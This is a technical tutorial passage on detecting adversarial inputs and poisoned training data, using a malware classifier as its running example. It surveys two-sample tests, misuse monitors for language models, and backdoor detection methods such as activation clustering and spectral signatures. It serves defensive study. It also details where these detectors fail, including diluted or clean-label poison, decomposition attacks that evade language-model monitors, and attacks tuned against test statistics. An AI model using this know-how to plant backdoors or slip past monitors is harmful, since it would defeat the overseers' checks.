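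The malware company can choose between a trained detector and the distance score by adapting the method of leaving one dataset out. It should group its known attacks by how the attackers made them, for example by padding or by packing, and train the detector on all groups except one. It can then test both approaches on the remaining group, at the false positive rate it will use in practice. A random split of the attacks would be misleading, because files made with the same tool would end up in both the training set and the test set.

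If each detector catches attacks that the other misses, the company can run both and divide the permitted false alarms between them. It may be better to give the distance score the larger share just after a new kind of attack appears, because the company needs labelled examples to retrain the other detector. If it waits 30 days for reliable labels, as Joyce and colleagues did, the distance score may be its only useful warning in the meantime.

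## Testing a batch of inputs for a change of distribution

The detectors described so far score one input at a time. A test on a whole batch can also use evidence too weak to flag any single file, because weak evidence adds up over many files. This suits the malware company's weekly retraining, since the company can hold back a week of training files without blocking any customer.

### How a two-sample test works

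A two-sample test compares two sets of samples, here a clean reference of $n$ files and a new batch of $m$ files. It has four steps:

1. Assume that both sets come from the same distribution. This is the null hypothesis.
2. Compute a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ.
3. Mix the sets together, split the mixture at random into sets of $n$ and $m$ files, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this $R$ times to find out which values are normal under the null hypothesis.
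4. Compute the p-value, $p = (1+b)/(R+1)$, where $b$ is the number of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. Raise an alarm if $p$ is no greater than the chosen false positive rate $\alpha$.

Suppose the statistic is the difference between the two averages, the reference contains the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the batch contains 6, 7, 8 and 9. The averages differ by 5. With so few values, we can check every split instead of drawing random ones. Of the 70 splits, only the real one and the same one with the sets swapped give a difference of 5. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, so the test raises an alarm at $\alpha = 5\%$.

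The false positive rate is now per batch. At 5%, about one clean batch in 20 sets off an alarm, however many files it contains.

Comparing averages would miss a batch whose values are spread more widely around the same average. Most researchers in this field therefore use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar the samples are to one another. A function called a kernel measures the similarity. The Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical samples and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

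$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs: two reference samples, two batch samples, and one of each. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If it is 0.6 between them too, MMD² is 0. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function in a certain family can produce.

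Energy distance uses plain distances instead of similarities, so the signs are reversed:

$$\text{ED} = 2\,\overline{\|x-y\|} - \overline{\|x-x'\|} - \overline{\|y-y'\|}$$

Energy distance has no bandwidth $\sigma$ to choose, unlike maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel. The true value of either measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a test based on either can in principle detect any difference, given enough samples.

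### The first tests on adversarial examples

Grosse and colleagues, who also trained classifiers with an extra output class for attacks, first measured both quantities on sets of 1,000 MNIST digits. The MMD between clean training and test images was 0.105. A strong FGSM attack raised it to 0.603 and the saliency-map attack raised it to 0.140, but an attack on a decision tree, which changed about one pixel per image, left it almost unchanged at 0.100. Harmless changes also raised the MMD. Mirroring clean digits raised it to 0.306, and blurring them raised it to 1.021, more than any of these attacks did.

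They then ran the full test with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 rounds of resampling and a 0.05 threshold. Besides MNIST, they used DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps that they reduced to 955 features per app, and MicroRNA, a medical dataset with five measurements from each of 3,966 blood serum samples. Of these samples, 1,280 came from people with breast cancer. They called an attack confidently detected at a given sample size only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions, each on freshly drawn samples. The table shows how many adversarial examples were needed for confident detection. The SVM attack targets a support vector machine, here a simple linear classifier.

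| Dataset | FGSM | Saliency map | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

On clean data the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as it should at this threshold. Requiring 200 rejections out of 200 is a demanding standard, because a test that caught 98.5% of attacked batches would meet it only about one time in 20. But some of the DREBIN results are less impressive than they look, because FGSM and the SVM attack gave binary features non-binary values, which a simple format check would catch.

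Grosse and colleagues also tested each class separately, grouping inputs either by their original class or by the class the model predicted. With the better grouping, the number of inputs needed to detect the saliency-map attack on MNIST fell from 100 to 50, and 50 were enough to detect the decision-tree attack. They report that grouping by predicted class usually worked better, except for FGSM on MNIST, but the column labels in their results table indicate the reverse.

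The predicted class should work better. If an attacker alters a 3 to make the classifier label it an 8, the image still looks mostly like a 3. It therefore stands out more among real 8s than among real 3s, where only the attacker's small change is unusual. The predicted class is also the only one an operator knows when the input arrives. But if the attacks are spread evenly over ten classes, 50 per class means 500 in total.

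### Better kernels and statistics

The test did not carry over to photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reported that it failed on CIFAR-10, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with the same result. They blamed the Gaussian kernel, which compared images pixel by pixel with a bandwidth that nobody had tuned. Their test, SAMMD, instead compares activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It also tunes the kernel to maximise

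$$J = \frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma_{H_1}}$$

where $\sigma_{H_1}$ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when the two distributions differ. The test tunes the kernel on one part of the data and computes the p-value on the rest. Using the same samples for both would make chance differences look real. SAMMD detected more attacked batches than the existing tests for each of six attacks, using sets of 500 images. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) confirms the importance of the bandwidth: a Gaussian kernel works best when its width matches the scale of the change.

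Gao, Liu and colleagues also found that shuffling gives misleading p-values when samples depend on one another, as when an attacker makes four images from the same photograph. Clean data can cause the same problem. If a publisher submits 300 builds of one installer in a week, the real batch contains them all, but each random split scatters them over both sets, so the real batch looks abnormal. SAMMD uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that multiplies the samples' contributions by correlated random numbers to preserve some of the dependence. The malware company could also remove near-duplicates before testing.

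*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tunes an MMD test in a similar way, and also uses it to train a network that cleans attacked images. Training minimises the measured discrepancy between the network's outputs and clean images.

A newer test needs much smaller batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average position of the activations, while attacks often change how widely they spread. They measure spread as 1 minus the average similarity within a set, using a Gaussian kernel. If that similarity is 0.6 in the reference and 0.4 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the statistic is the squared difference, 0.04. For a second statistic, they add random noise to each image several times and compare how the activations respond, because attacked images tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where small changes have more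 effect. USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share.

At a 5% false positive rate, SAMMD detected 29% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images that were all attacked with PGD. The best competing test based on MMD detected 75%, and USAD detected practically all of them. With 50 images per batch and the same false positive rate, SAMMD detected 83%. Using more statistics can lower the detection rate, as when adding MMD to USAD reduced its rate against a very weak attack from 77% to 61%.

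### Keeping part of the test secret

An attacker who knows the statistic can try to keep it low. When Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to fool both the classifier and USAD, USAD's detection rate fell to 82% for batches of 10 but was still 99.8% for batches of 20. The detection rate of the spread statistic alone fell much further, from 100% to 19% for batches of 10. One response is to make the statistic depend on a secret key.

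Cheng and colleagues showed why this might help, using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to rank above those in the other. They drew a million values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and a million that were either −15 or 15. The test failed to detect the difference between the sets, with a p-value of 0.99, because half the values in the second set rank below nearly everything in the first and half rank above, so they cancel out.

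Their keyed test first passes every value through a secret polynomial, chosen afresh for each test. If the polynomial is $x^2$, both −15 and 15 become 225, while the clean values become 9 on average. Nearly all the planted values now rank above the clean ones, and the test detects them. A polynomial such as $x^3$ would not help, because it leaves the planted values at opposite extremes. The test therefore uses several polynomials and combines their p-values by Stouffer's method:

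$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th p-value converted to a position on the standard normal curve and $\ell$ is the number of polynomials.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments used sets of 50 values and nine polynomials of degree up to four. The planted values lay at equal distances on either side of zero. Across 1,000 simulations for each of four distances, the combined p-values for poisoned sets stayed close to zero, while clean sets did not appear to be much affected.

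This was a small demonstration on single numbers. The coefficients were −1, 0 or 1, which allows just 234 polynomials, so an attacker could check his samples against every one. Stouffer's method also assumes independent p-values, but these came from the same data, so an operator should calibrate the combined result on clean batches. For malware, the company could use secret random combinations of file features instead of polynomials, but we can't tell from this experiment how well that would work.

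### When most of the batch is clean

Most of the detection rates so far come from batches made up entirely of attacks. In practice an attacker's files arrive among many clean ones. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is adversarial, the batch comes from a mixture of the clean distribution $P$ and the attack distribution $A$, and

$$\text{MMD}\bigl(P,\,(1-\pi)P + \pi A\bigr) = \pi\,\text{MMD}(P,A)$$

The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to $\pi$, so MMD² shrinks in proportion to $\pi^2$. The random variation in MMD² between two clean sets of $m$ samples each shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, so $m$ must grow roughly as $1/\pi^2$ to keep the attack equally detectable. If 50 samples are enough when all are attacks, about 5,000 are needed when one in 10 is, and about 500,000 when one in 100 is. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the real numbers depend on the attack and the kernel.

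The reference has to grow as well. The quantity that matters is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

which is always smaller than either set. Two sets of 50 give 25, and two sets of 5,000 give 2,500. With a reference of 50,000 files, a batch of about 2,630 would also give 2,500. With a reference of 100 files, no batch can push $N_{\text{eff}}$ above 100.

Zhou and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested USAD with 100 reference images and a stronger PGD attack. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm.

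| Share of attacks | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

At 2%, the alarm rate was barely above the 5% expected for clean data, even with a batch of 1,000. Making the batch 20 times larger raised $N_{\text{eff}}$ only from 33 to 91.

### Testing the queries from one account

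The company can counter dilution by grouping files, for example by account, before it tests them. Fifty malicious files among a day's 1,000,000 make up 0.005% of the total, far too few for any of these tests to detect. But if they all came from an account that submitted 60 files, they make up 83% of that account's files. A suitable reference is difficult to find, because a games publisher's files will differ from the average customer's for innocent reasons. The account's earlier files are a better reference, if there are any.

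*PRADA* (2018) needs no clean reference because it compares a client's queries with each other. It was designed to detect model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a model to build a copy of it. PRADA measures the distances between a client's queries and tests how closely they fit a normal distribution. Ordinary queries produce roughly normal distances, while an attacker chooses queries at controlled distances to learn as much as possible from each. Someone who repeatedly edits one file to get it past the malware classifier would probably produce unusual distances too, but could disguise them by adding filler queries.

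A series of requests to a language model can be harmful even if each request looks innocent. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a forbidden task into such requests and makes them in separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across a user's conversations, and found that decomposition attacks could still often evade it. *Magnet* (2026), which is unrelated to the image detector MagNet, found that checks on single sessions fail when the harmful goal is spread over many. It recommends tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time, but warns that noisy content can fool a monitor that compresses this history too crudely.

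*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors built on six language models. On decomposed misuse, sequential monitors had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the baseline. On injections, however, their AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.71, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the baseline. The "sequential_action" variant beat the baseline on decomposed misuse with all six models and on injections with five. These monitors are not two-sample tests and lack the same control over false alarms, so an operator has to measure their false positive rates separately.

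### Repeated tests and false alarms

Testing accounts separately means running many more tests. If the company tests 10,000 clean accounts a day at $\alpha = 5\%$, it will get about 500 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a day on average, it has to lower $\alpha$ to 0.01%, and each test then needs at least 9,999 random splits.

Testing the same stream repeatedly causes a similar problem. Twenty independent tests at 5% have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) shows false alarms rising when an operator repeats a related kernel test as data accumulates. A Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, restored control of the false alarm rate. For weekly tests over a year, the threshold would be 5%/52, or about 0.1%. The correction makes every test less sensitive, and the operator has to fix the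 number of tests in advance.

Anytime-valid tests let the operator check after every new sample. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) defines them by the requirement

$$\Pr\nolimits_{H_0}(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the first alarm and $H_0$ is the null hypothesis. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, even if the test runs forever.

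One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on differences between the two streams. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) bases the bets on kernels, and *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) bases them on a model that keeps learning to tell which stream a sample came from. The test raises an alarm if the gambler reaches \$20. If the streams have the same distribution, he cannot expect to make money, and the chance that he ever reaches \$20 is at most 5%.

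If the gambler stakes a fifth of his money on each guess at even odds, a correct guess multiplies his money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. With a model that guesses correctly 70% of the time, he would typically reach \$20 in about 50 guesses. The 2023 method remains valid when the data drifts, but a frozen reference still isn't safe, because if the incoming files drift and the reference doesn't, the two streams really do differ.

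### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the batch differs from the reference, but ordinary drift can also cause one, and it does not identify any individual file as an attack. Zhou and colleagues tested their two statistics separately on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs similar to CIFAR-10. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the clean batches. With thresholds raised until only 1% of these batches set off an alarm, the statistics still detected more than 99% of batches made up entirely of PGD examples. An operator can therefore set the thresholds using harmless changes it is willing to tolerate, though an attack diluted with clean inputs might then go undetected.

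After an alarm, the company should postpone retraining on the batch and run detectors that score single files. Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate each input's contribution to the USAD statistic, so analysts can examine the files with the highest contributions first. The guaranteed false positive rate applies only to the batch as a whole, so a high contribution is not enough to call a file malicious.

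Analysts should also examine some files chosen at random. If 10% of the batch is malicious, a random sample of 20 files has an 88% chance of including at least one attack. If only 1% is malicious, the chance is 18%, so 20 clean files would be weak evidence that the alarm was false.

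## Finding injected samples in a labelled training set

To find the planted files behind an alarm on a batch, the malware company has to search the training set itself, often without trusted files to compare against. It does have labels, which most text collected for language models lacks. An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless usually plants files labelled benign, and these may stand out from other files with the same label. Most methods therefore follow the same procedure:

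1. Group the samples by label.
2. Score each sample by how badly it fits its group.
3. Remove the samples with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the model on the rest.
5. Check the new model and the samples removed.

Grouping samples by label helps because a photograph of a plane is ordinary in a mixed collection but odd among pictures labelled "bird". The final check is difficult because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, which still got 92% to 93% of ordinary test images right, the same as a classifier trained on clean data.

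### Removing samples far from their class

The simplest score is the distance from a sample to the centre of its class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two rules of this kind for classifiers with two classes. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of the class on the label and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centre of the other class, they keep a sample $x$ only if

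$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le r \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|(x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\bigr| \le s$$

The sphere rule, on the left, limits distance from the centre in every direction, while the slab rule, on the right, limits only movement along the line between the two centres. Suppose benign files centre on (0, 0) and malicious files on (10, 0), with $r = 8$ and $s = 40$. A file labelled benign at (6, 0), closer to the malicious centre than to the benign one, passes the sphere rule but fails the slab rule, because 6 × 10 = 60 exceeds $s$. A file labelled benign at (0, 7) is further from the benign centre but passes both rules.

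Steinhardt and colleagues then calculated a limit on the damage that an attacker could do with samples that pass both rules. Suppose he adds $\varepsilon n$ samples to $n$ clean ones, all from the set $F$ of samples that the rules accept. For any model $\theta$, let

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D_c}\ell(\theta;z) + \varepsilon\max_{z \in F}\ell(\theta;z)$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. No planted sample can have a higher loss than the worst sample in $F$, so all of them together add at most the second term. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and planted data, so that total cannot exceed $U(\theta)$. The trained model's loss on the clean data is only part of the total, so it cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ either.

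For example, suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any accepted sample. Poison equal to 30% of the clean data then cannot push the trained model's clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The researchers' algorithm searches for the model that gives the lowest limit. It repeatedly finds the accepted sample with the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The samples it finds also form a strong attack, which shows how close a real attacker could come to the limit.

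The limit is approximate. It assumes that new data resembles the clean training data and that discarding clean outliers does little harm. It does not cover neural networks. Calculating it also requires clean data, so it is more useful for choosing a filter than for certifying a model already trained on suspect data.

The table shows the test error under attack. Dogfish is a set of photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB is a set of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative.

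| Data | Class centres | Poison, relative to clean data | Error without poison | Error under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The filter caught none of this poison because the attack was designed to use only samples that pass. Steinhardt and colleagues made the filter strict, setting the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each rule alone would discard 30% of the clean samples. On the two image datasets, the attacker could do almost nothing within these limits as long as the filter used the true class centres. An attacker can do much more within the same limits on the film reviews, because they contain nearly 90,000 different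 words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict.

A real defender does not know the true centres. If he estimates them from the poisoned data, the attacker can pull a centre towards the planted samples, which tilts the slab and lets in samples that the true slab would exclude. With poison at 5% or less, the digits were still safe. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attackers can break filters of this general kind.

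A small trusted set prevents the attacker from moving the centre. Paudice and colleagues used 200 trusted emails in their spam experiment and 800 trusted images when they ran the same test on the digits 1 and 7. In the digit test, poison amounting to 20% of the training set raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. With a filter that should discard about 1% of clean images, the error was 3.9% without poison and 7.0% under attack, so the attack still raised the error. They don't report what share of the poison the filter caught.

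The best score also depended on the data. A method based on local density did best on the emails and worst on the images, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 pixels per image. Flipped labels were a problem here too, raising the error on the emails to 18.0%, which the filter reduced only to 14.9%.

### Rejecting samples that make the model worse

Instead of measuring how odd a sample looks, the company can measure the harm it does. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for spam filters in 2008, under the name "reject on negative impact". If $T$ is a training set and $A$ is the accuracy on trusted test samples, the impact of a sample $x$ is

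$$I(x) = A(T \cup \{x\}) - A(T)$$

and the method discards $x$ if the impact is clearly negative. A file that lies near the centre of its class but carries the wrong label could pass a distance rule and still fail this test.

The main problem is computing time. Paudice and colleagues point out that the method has to retrain and test the model for every sample. At one minute per file, the company would need 35 days to check a week's 50,500 files. Influence functions, which estimate a sample's effect without retraining, can reduce this time.

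The effect of one file is also hard to measure. With 1,000 trusted test files, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one of the 50,500 training files will rarely change even one prediction. If the attacker plants 500 similar files, removing one leaves 499, so each file appears harmless on its own. The company could avoid both problems by testing files in groups, such as all those from one account.

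The method can't detect a well-made backdoor, because the damage appears only on inputs with the trigger, and the defender has no such inputs to test with. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Miller and colleagues add that the comparison needs a clean set to begin with. They call the problem harder when poison may be anywhere in the data and no timestamp or other marker identifies a clean part.

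### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method needs no trusted data. It assumes that a poisoned network puts planted and clean samples in the same class based on different features. If an attacker adds stickers to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits, the network learns to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. It recognises real speed limit signs by other features. The two kinds of sample should therefore produce different activations, even though the prediction is the same.

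The method trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample. It groups the samples by class, reduces each list of activations to ten numbers, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each class into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tested three ways of deciding:

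- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the cluster, then use it to classify the cluster. If $l$ samples get the class on their label and $p$ get the most common other class, the cluster is suspicious if $l/p$ is below 1.
- **Relative size.** Suspect a cluster that is much smaller than the other, assuming that planted samples are a minority.
- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all samples. Distances of 2 and 8 give 0.75, while 4 and 5 give 0.2. A high score means that the two clusters are well separated, so the smaller one may be poison.

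Suppose the malware company removes a cluster of 200 files labelled benign, and a network trained without them classifies 10 as benign and 190 as malicious. Then $l/p$ is 10/190, or about 0.05, which suggests that the cluster is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues report that, with poison making up 10% of the MNIST data, their clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly into clean and planted. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 99.96%. These two scores are consistent only if about a third of the images were poison, so they may come from the researchers' test with 33% poison. They report nearly identical results for 10%, 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method found every planted sample and misclassified no clean ones on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison and on film reviews with 10%.

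Deciding which classes contained poison was harder. The table gives the range over ten classes, each with and without poison.

| Measure | Classes with poison | Clean classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reclassification, $l/p$ | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only reclassification separated the classes with injected samples from the clean ones by a wide margin. No threshold on the silhouette score would have sorted all the classes correctly. If the company mistakes a clean class for one with injected samples, it throws away 30% to 47% of that class.

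An analyst can look at a cluster before the company deletes it. In the film reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included that signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

The company can correct the labels of a planted cluster and continue training instead of deleting the cluster. In a test on MNIST with 33% poison, this took 14 passes over the corrected images, while training from scratch took 80 passes over all the data. For each digit, the error on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

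In all of these tests, the planted samples came from a different class than the one on their label. In a clean-label attack on the malware company, the planted programs would really be benign. A network trained without them would still classify them as benign, so the reclassification check would pass them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a deep nearest-neighbour defence against some other clean-label attacks. It suits planted images that look right for their label but have activations like those of another class, because their neighbours then carry a different label. The planted programs would probably have benign neighbours, so this defence would miss them too. According to the overview, activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

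### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also use activations, but they look for one direction along which the planted samples stand out. For each label, their method subtracts the average activations $\hat R$ from the activations $R(x_i)$ of every sample. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, and scores each sample by how far it lies along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i)-\hat R)^\top v\bigr)^2$$

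The method removes the highest-scoring samples of each label and retrains the model. The traffic detector on the Abilene network took almost the opposite approach, treating the directions of greatest variation as normal.

To see when this works, suppose a class has eight clean points, four at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1), and two injected points at a single location. The table compares injected points far from the clean ones with injected points close to them.

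| | Injected points at (10, 0) | Injected points at (1, 0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all ten points | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Clean points after subtracting the average | (−2, ±1) | (−0.2, ±1) |
| Injected points after subtracting the average | (8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| Sum of squares along the first axis | 160 | 1.6 |
| Sum of squares along the second axis | 8 | 8 |
| Direction of greatest variation | First axis | Second axis |
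| Score of each clean point | 4 | 1 |
| Score of each injected point | 64 | 0 |

At (10, 0), the injected points have by far the highest scores, so the method removes them. At (1, 0), they have the lowest scores, so the method keeps them and removes clean points instead.

Injected samples must therefore be numerous and distinct enough to determine the direction of greatest variance. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and their average lies at distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. In the example, they add 0.16 × 100 = 16 for the distant points and 0.16 for the close ones, while the variance along the second axis is 0.8. The direction of greatest variance switches when the injected points are about 2.2 from the clean average.

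Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups, apart from a small share of each, if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If poison makes up 10% of the class, its average must lie at least 7.7$\sigma$ from the clean average. At 1% the distance is 24.5$\sigma$, and at 0.1% it is 77$\sigma$. The method often works at shorter distances, as in the example, but smaller amounts of poison still have to be more distinct.

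Training a network exaggerates the difference between planted and clean images, because the trigger is a very reliable sign of the attacker's class and the network learns to respond to it more strongly. Tran and colleagues could not find the planted images from raw pixels, but could from activations near the end of the network. When they added planes labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the activations, which measures variation along the direction in which they vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest was 1,207.

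The tests covered 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, each tried once with 250 planted images and once with 500, equal to 5% and 10% of the 5,000 clean images in the target class. With 250, the method removed 97% of the planted images overall, but in the worst case it left 57 of them. With 500, it removed 99.8% and never left more than seven. In the five cases where more than one of the 250 images remained, the backdoor had worked on less than 90% of triggered test images. This fits the explanation that a network does less to separate triggered images from clean ones when it responds weakly to the trigger. After retraining, triggered images got the attacker's label about as rarely as in a network trained on clean data.

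Tran and colleagues do not report how much clean data their method discards, but the amount can be calculated from their algorithm. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of planted images from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With 250 planted images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, which discards about 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. With 500 planted images, it discards about 14%. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed.

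A class that contains several natural groups could confuse the method, since the main direction of variation might reflect those groups instead of the injected samples. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets and still removed every car planted there. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and activation clustering still sorted over 99.9% of its images correctly. In both experiments, training did not require the network to distinguish the merged groups. The same might be true of training on real malware labels, but benign software has many more than two or three natural groups.

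### Finding smaller amounts of poison

Attacks can work with much less poison than these tests used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies spectral signatures to models of program code, reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% poison. But Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in their traffic sign classifier when poisoned samples made up 10% or less of the target class. A defender therefore cannot assume that a small amount of poison is harmless because a similar amount failed in another experiment.

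*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) makes weak signatures easier to see. It first estimates the average and covariance of the clean activations with robust statistics, so that a minority of planted samples has little influence on the estimates. It then whitens the activations, rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction.

Suppose that in the failed example, with injected points at (1, 0), the clean points also vary slightly along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and still have a standard deviation of 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1, which moves the injected points to (10, 0) and leaves the clean points with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The first axis now has the most variation, so the injected points get the highest scores.

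Hayase and colleagues report that, in their own tests on known attacks, SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that succeeded, including some with too little poison for earlier methods to detect. The method needs a good estimate of the clean covariance, which is hard to get if a class has few samples and the network has many activations. Whitening can also magnify harmless differences, so if most benign files barely vary in some respect, a small group of unusual but legitimate programs may stand out as strongly as poison.

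### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

Suppose 500 benign files in the training set contain the same odd byte sequence. An attacker may have put it there, or a little-known compiler may write it into every program it builds. If the files are identical in both cases, an algorithm that uses only the training set must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that without information about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature, so detecting backdoors in general is impossible. Every defence that works must therefore assume something about how poisoned data differs from clean data, and they find that earlier defences often left this assumption unstated. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data,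 define this formally, and derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees that hold only if the assumption is true.

The table describes the other methods in the same way. Its last column gives invented examples of clean data that could cause a false alarm.

| Method | Assumption about planted samples | Clean data that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class | They lie far from clean samples with the same label | One unusual but legitimate program |
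| Negative impact | They lower accuracy on trusted samples | Correctly labelled programs that resemble malware |
| Activation clustering | They form a separate, smaller cluster | A rare type of program within the class |
| Spectral signatures | They dominate the direction of greatest variation | A large group of games among office software |
| SPECTRE | They stand out after whitening | Many builds of one unusual installer |
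| Khaddaj and colleagues | They share the strongest feature | A compiler's mark found only in benign files |

Natural features can also act as backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. It applied activation clustering to sets of clean images and to sets that also contained images with these triggers. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. This was a hard test for a method designed to find planted training data, but it shows that unpoisoned networks can have the same weakness as poisoned ones without showing the signs that the method looks for.

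The argument matters less for the malware company than it first appears to, because the company has information beyond the contents of its files, such as who submitted them and when. If 480 of the 500 files came from accounts opened in the same week, an attack is a much more likely explanation than an obscure compiler.

The company may also need to act in either case, because if the byte sequence makes the classifier label a program benign, an attacker can copy it into malware, whoever first wrote it. The company could add the sequence to copies of known malware, label them malicious and retrain. The sequence would then no longer distinguish benign files from malicious ones, and the company would not have to discard 500 files that may be legitimate.

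### How much to remove

Tran and colleagues' algorithm requires an upper limit on the number of planted files, which a defender has to guess in practice. If the attacker planted 500 files and the company assumes 200, it removes 300 files from each class and leaves at least 200 planted files behind. With the same assumption and no attack, it discards 300 clean files from each class.

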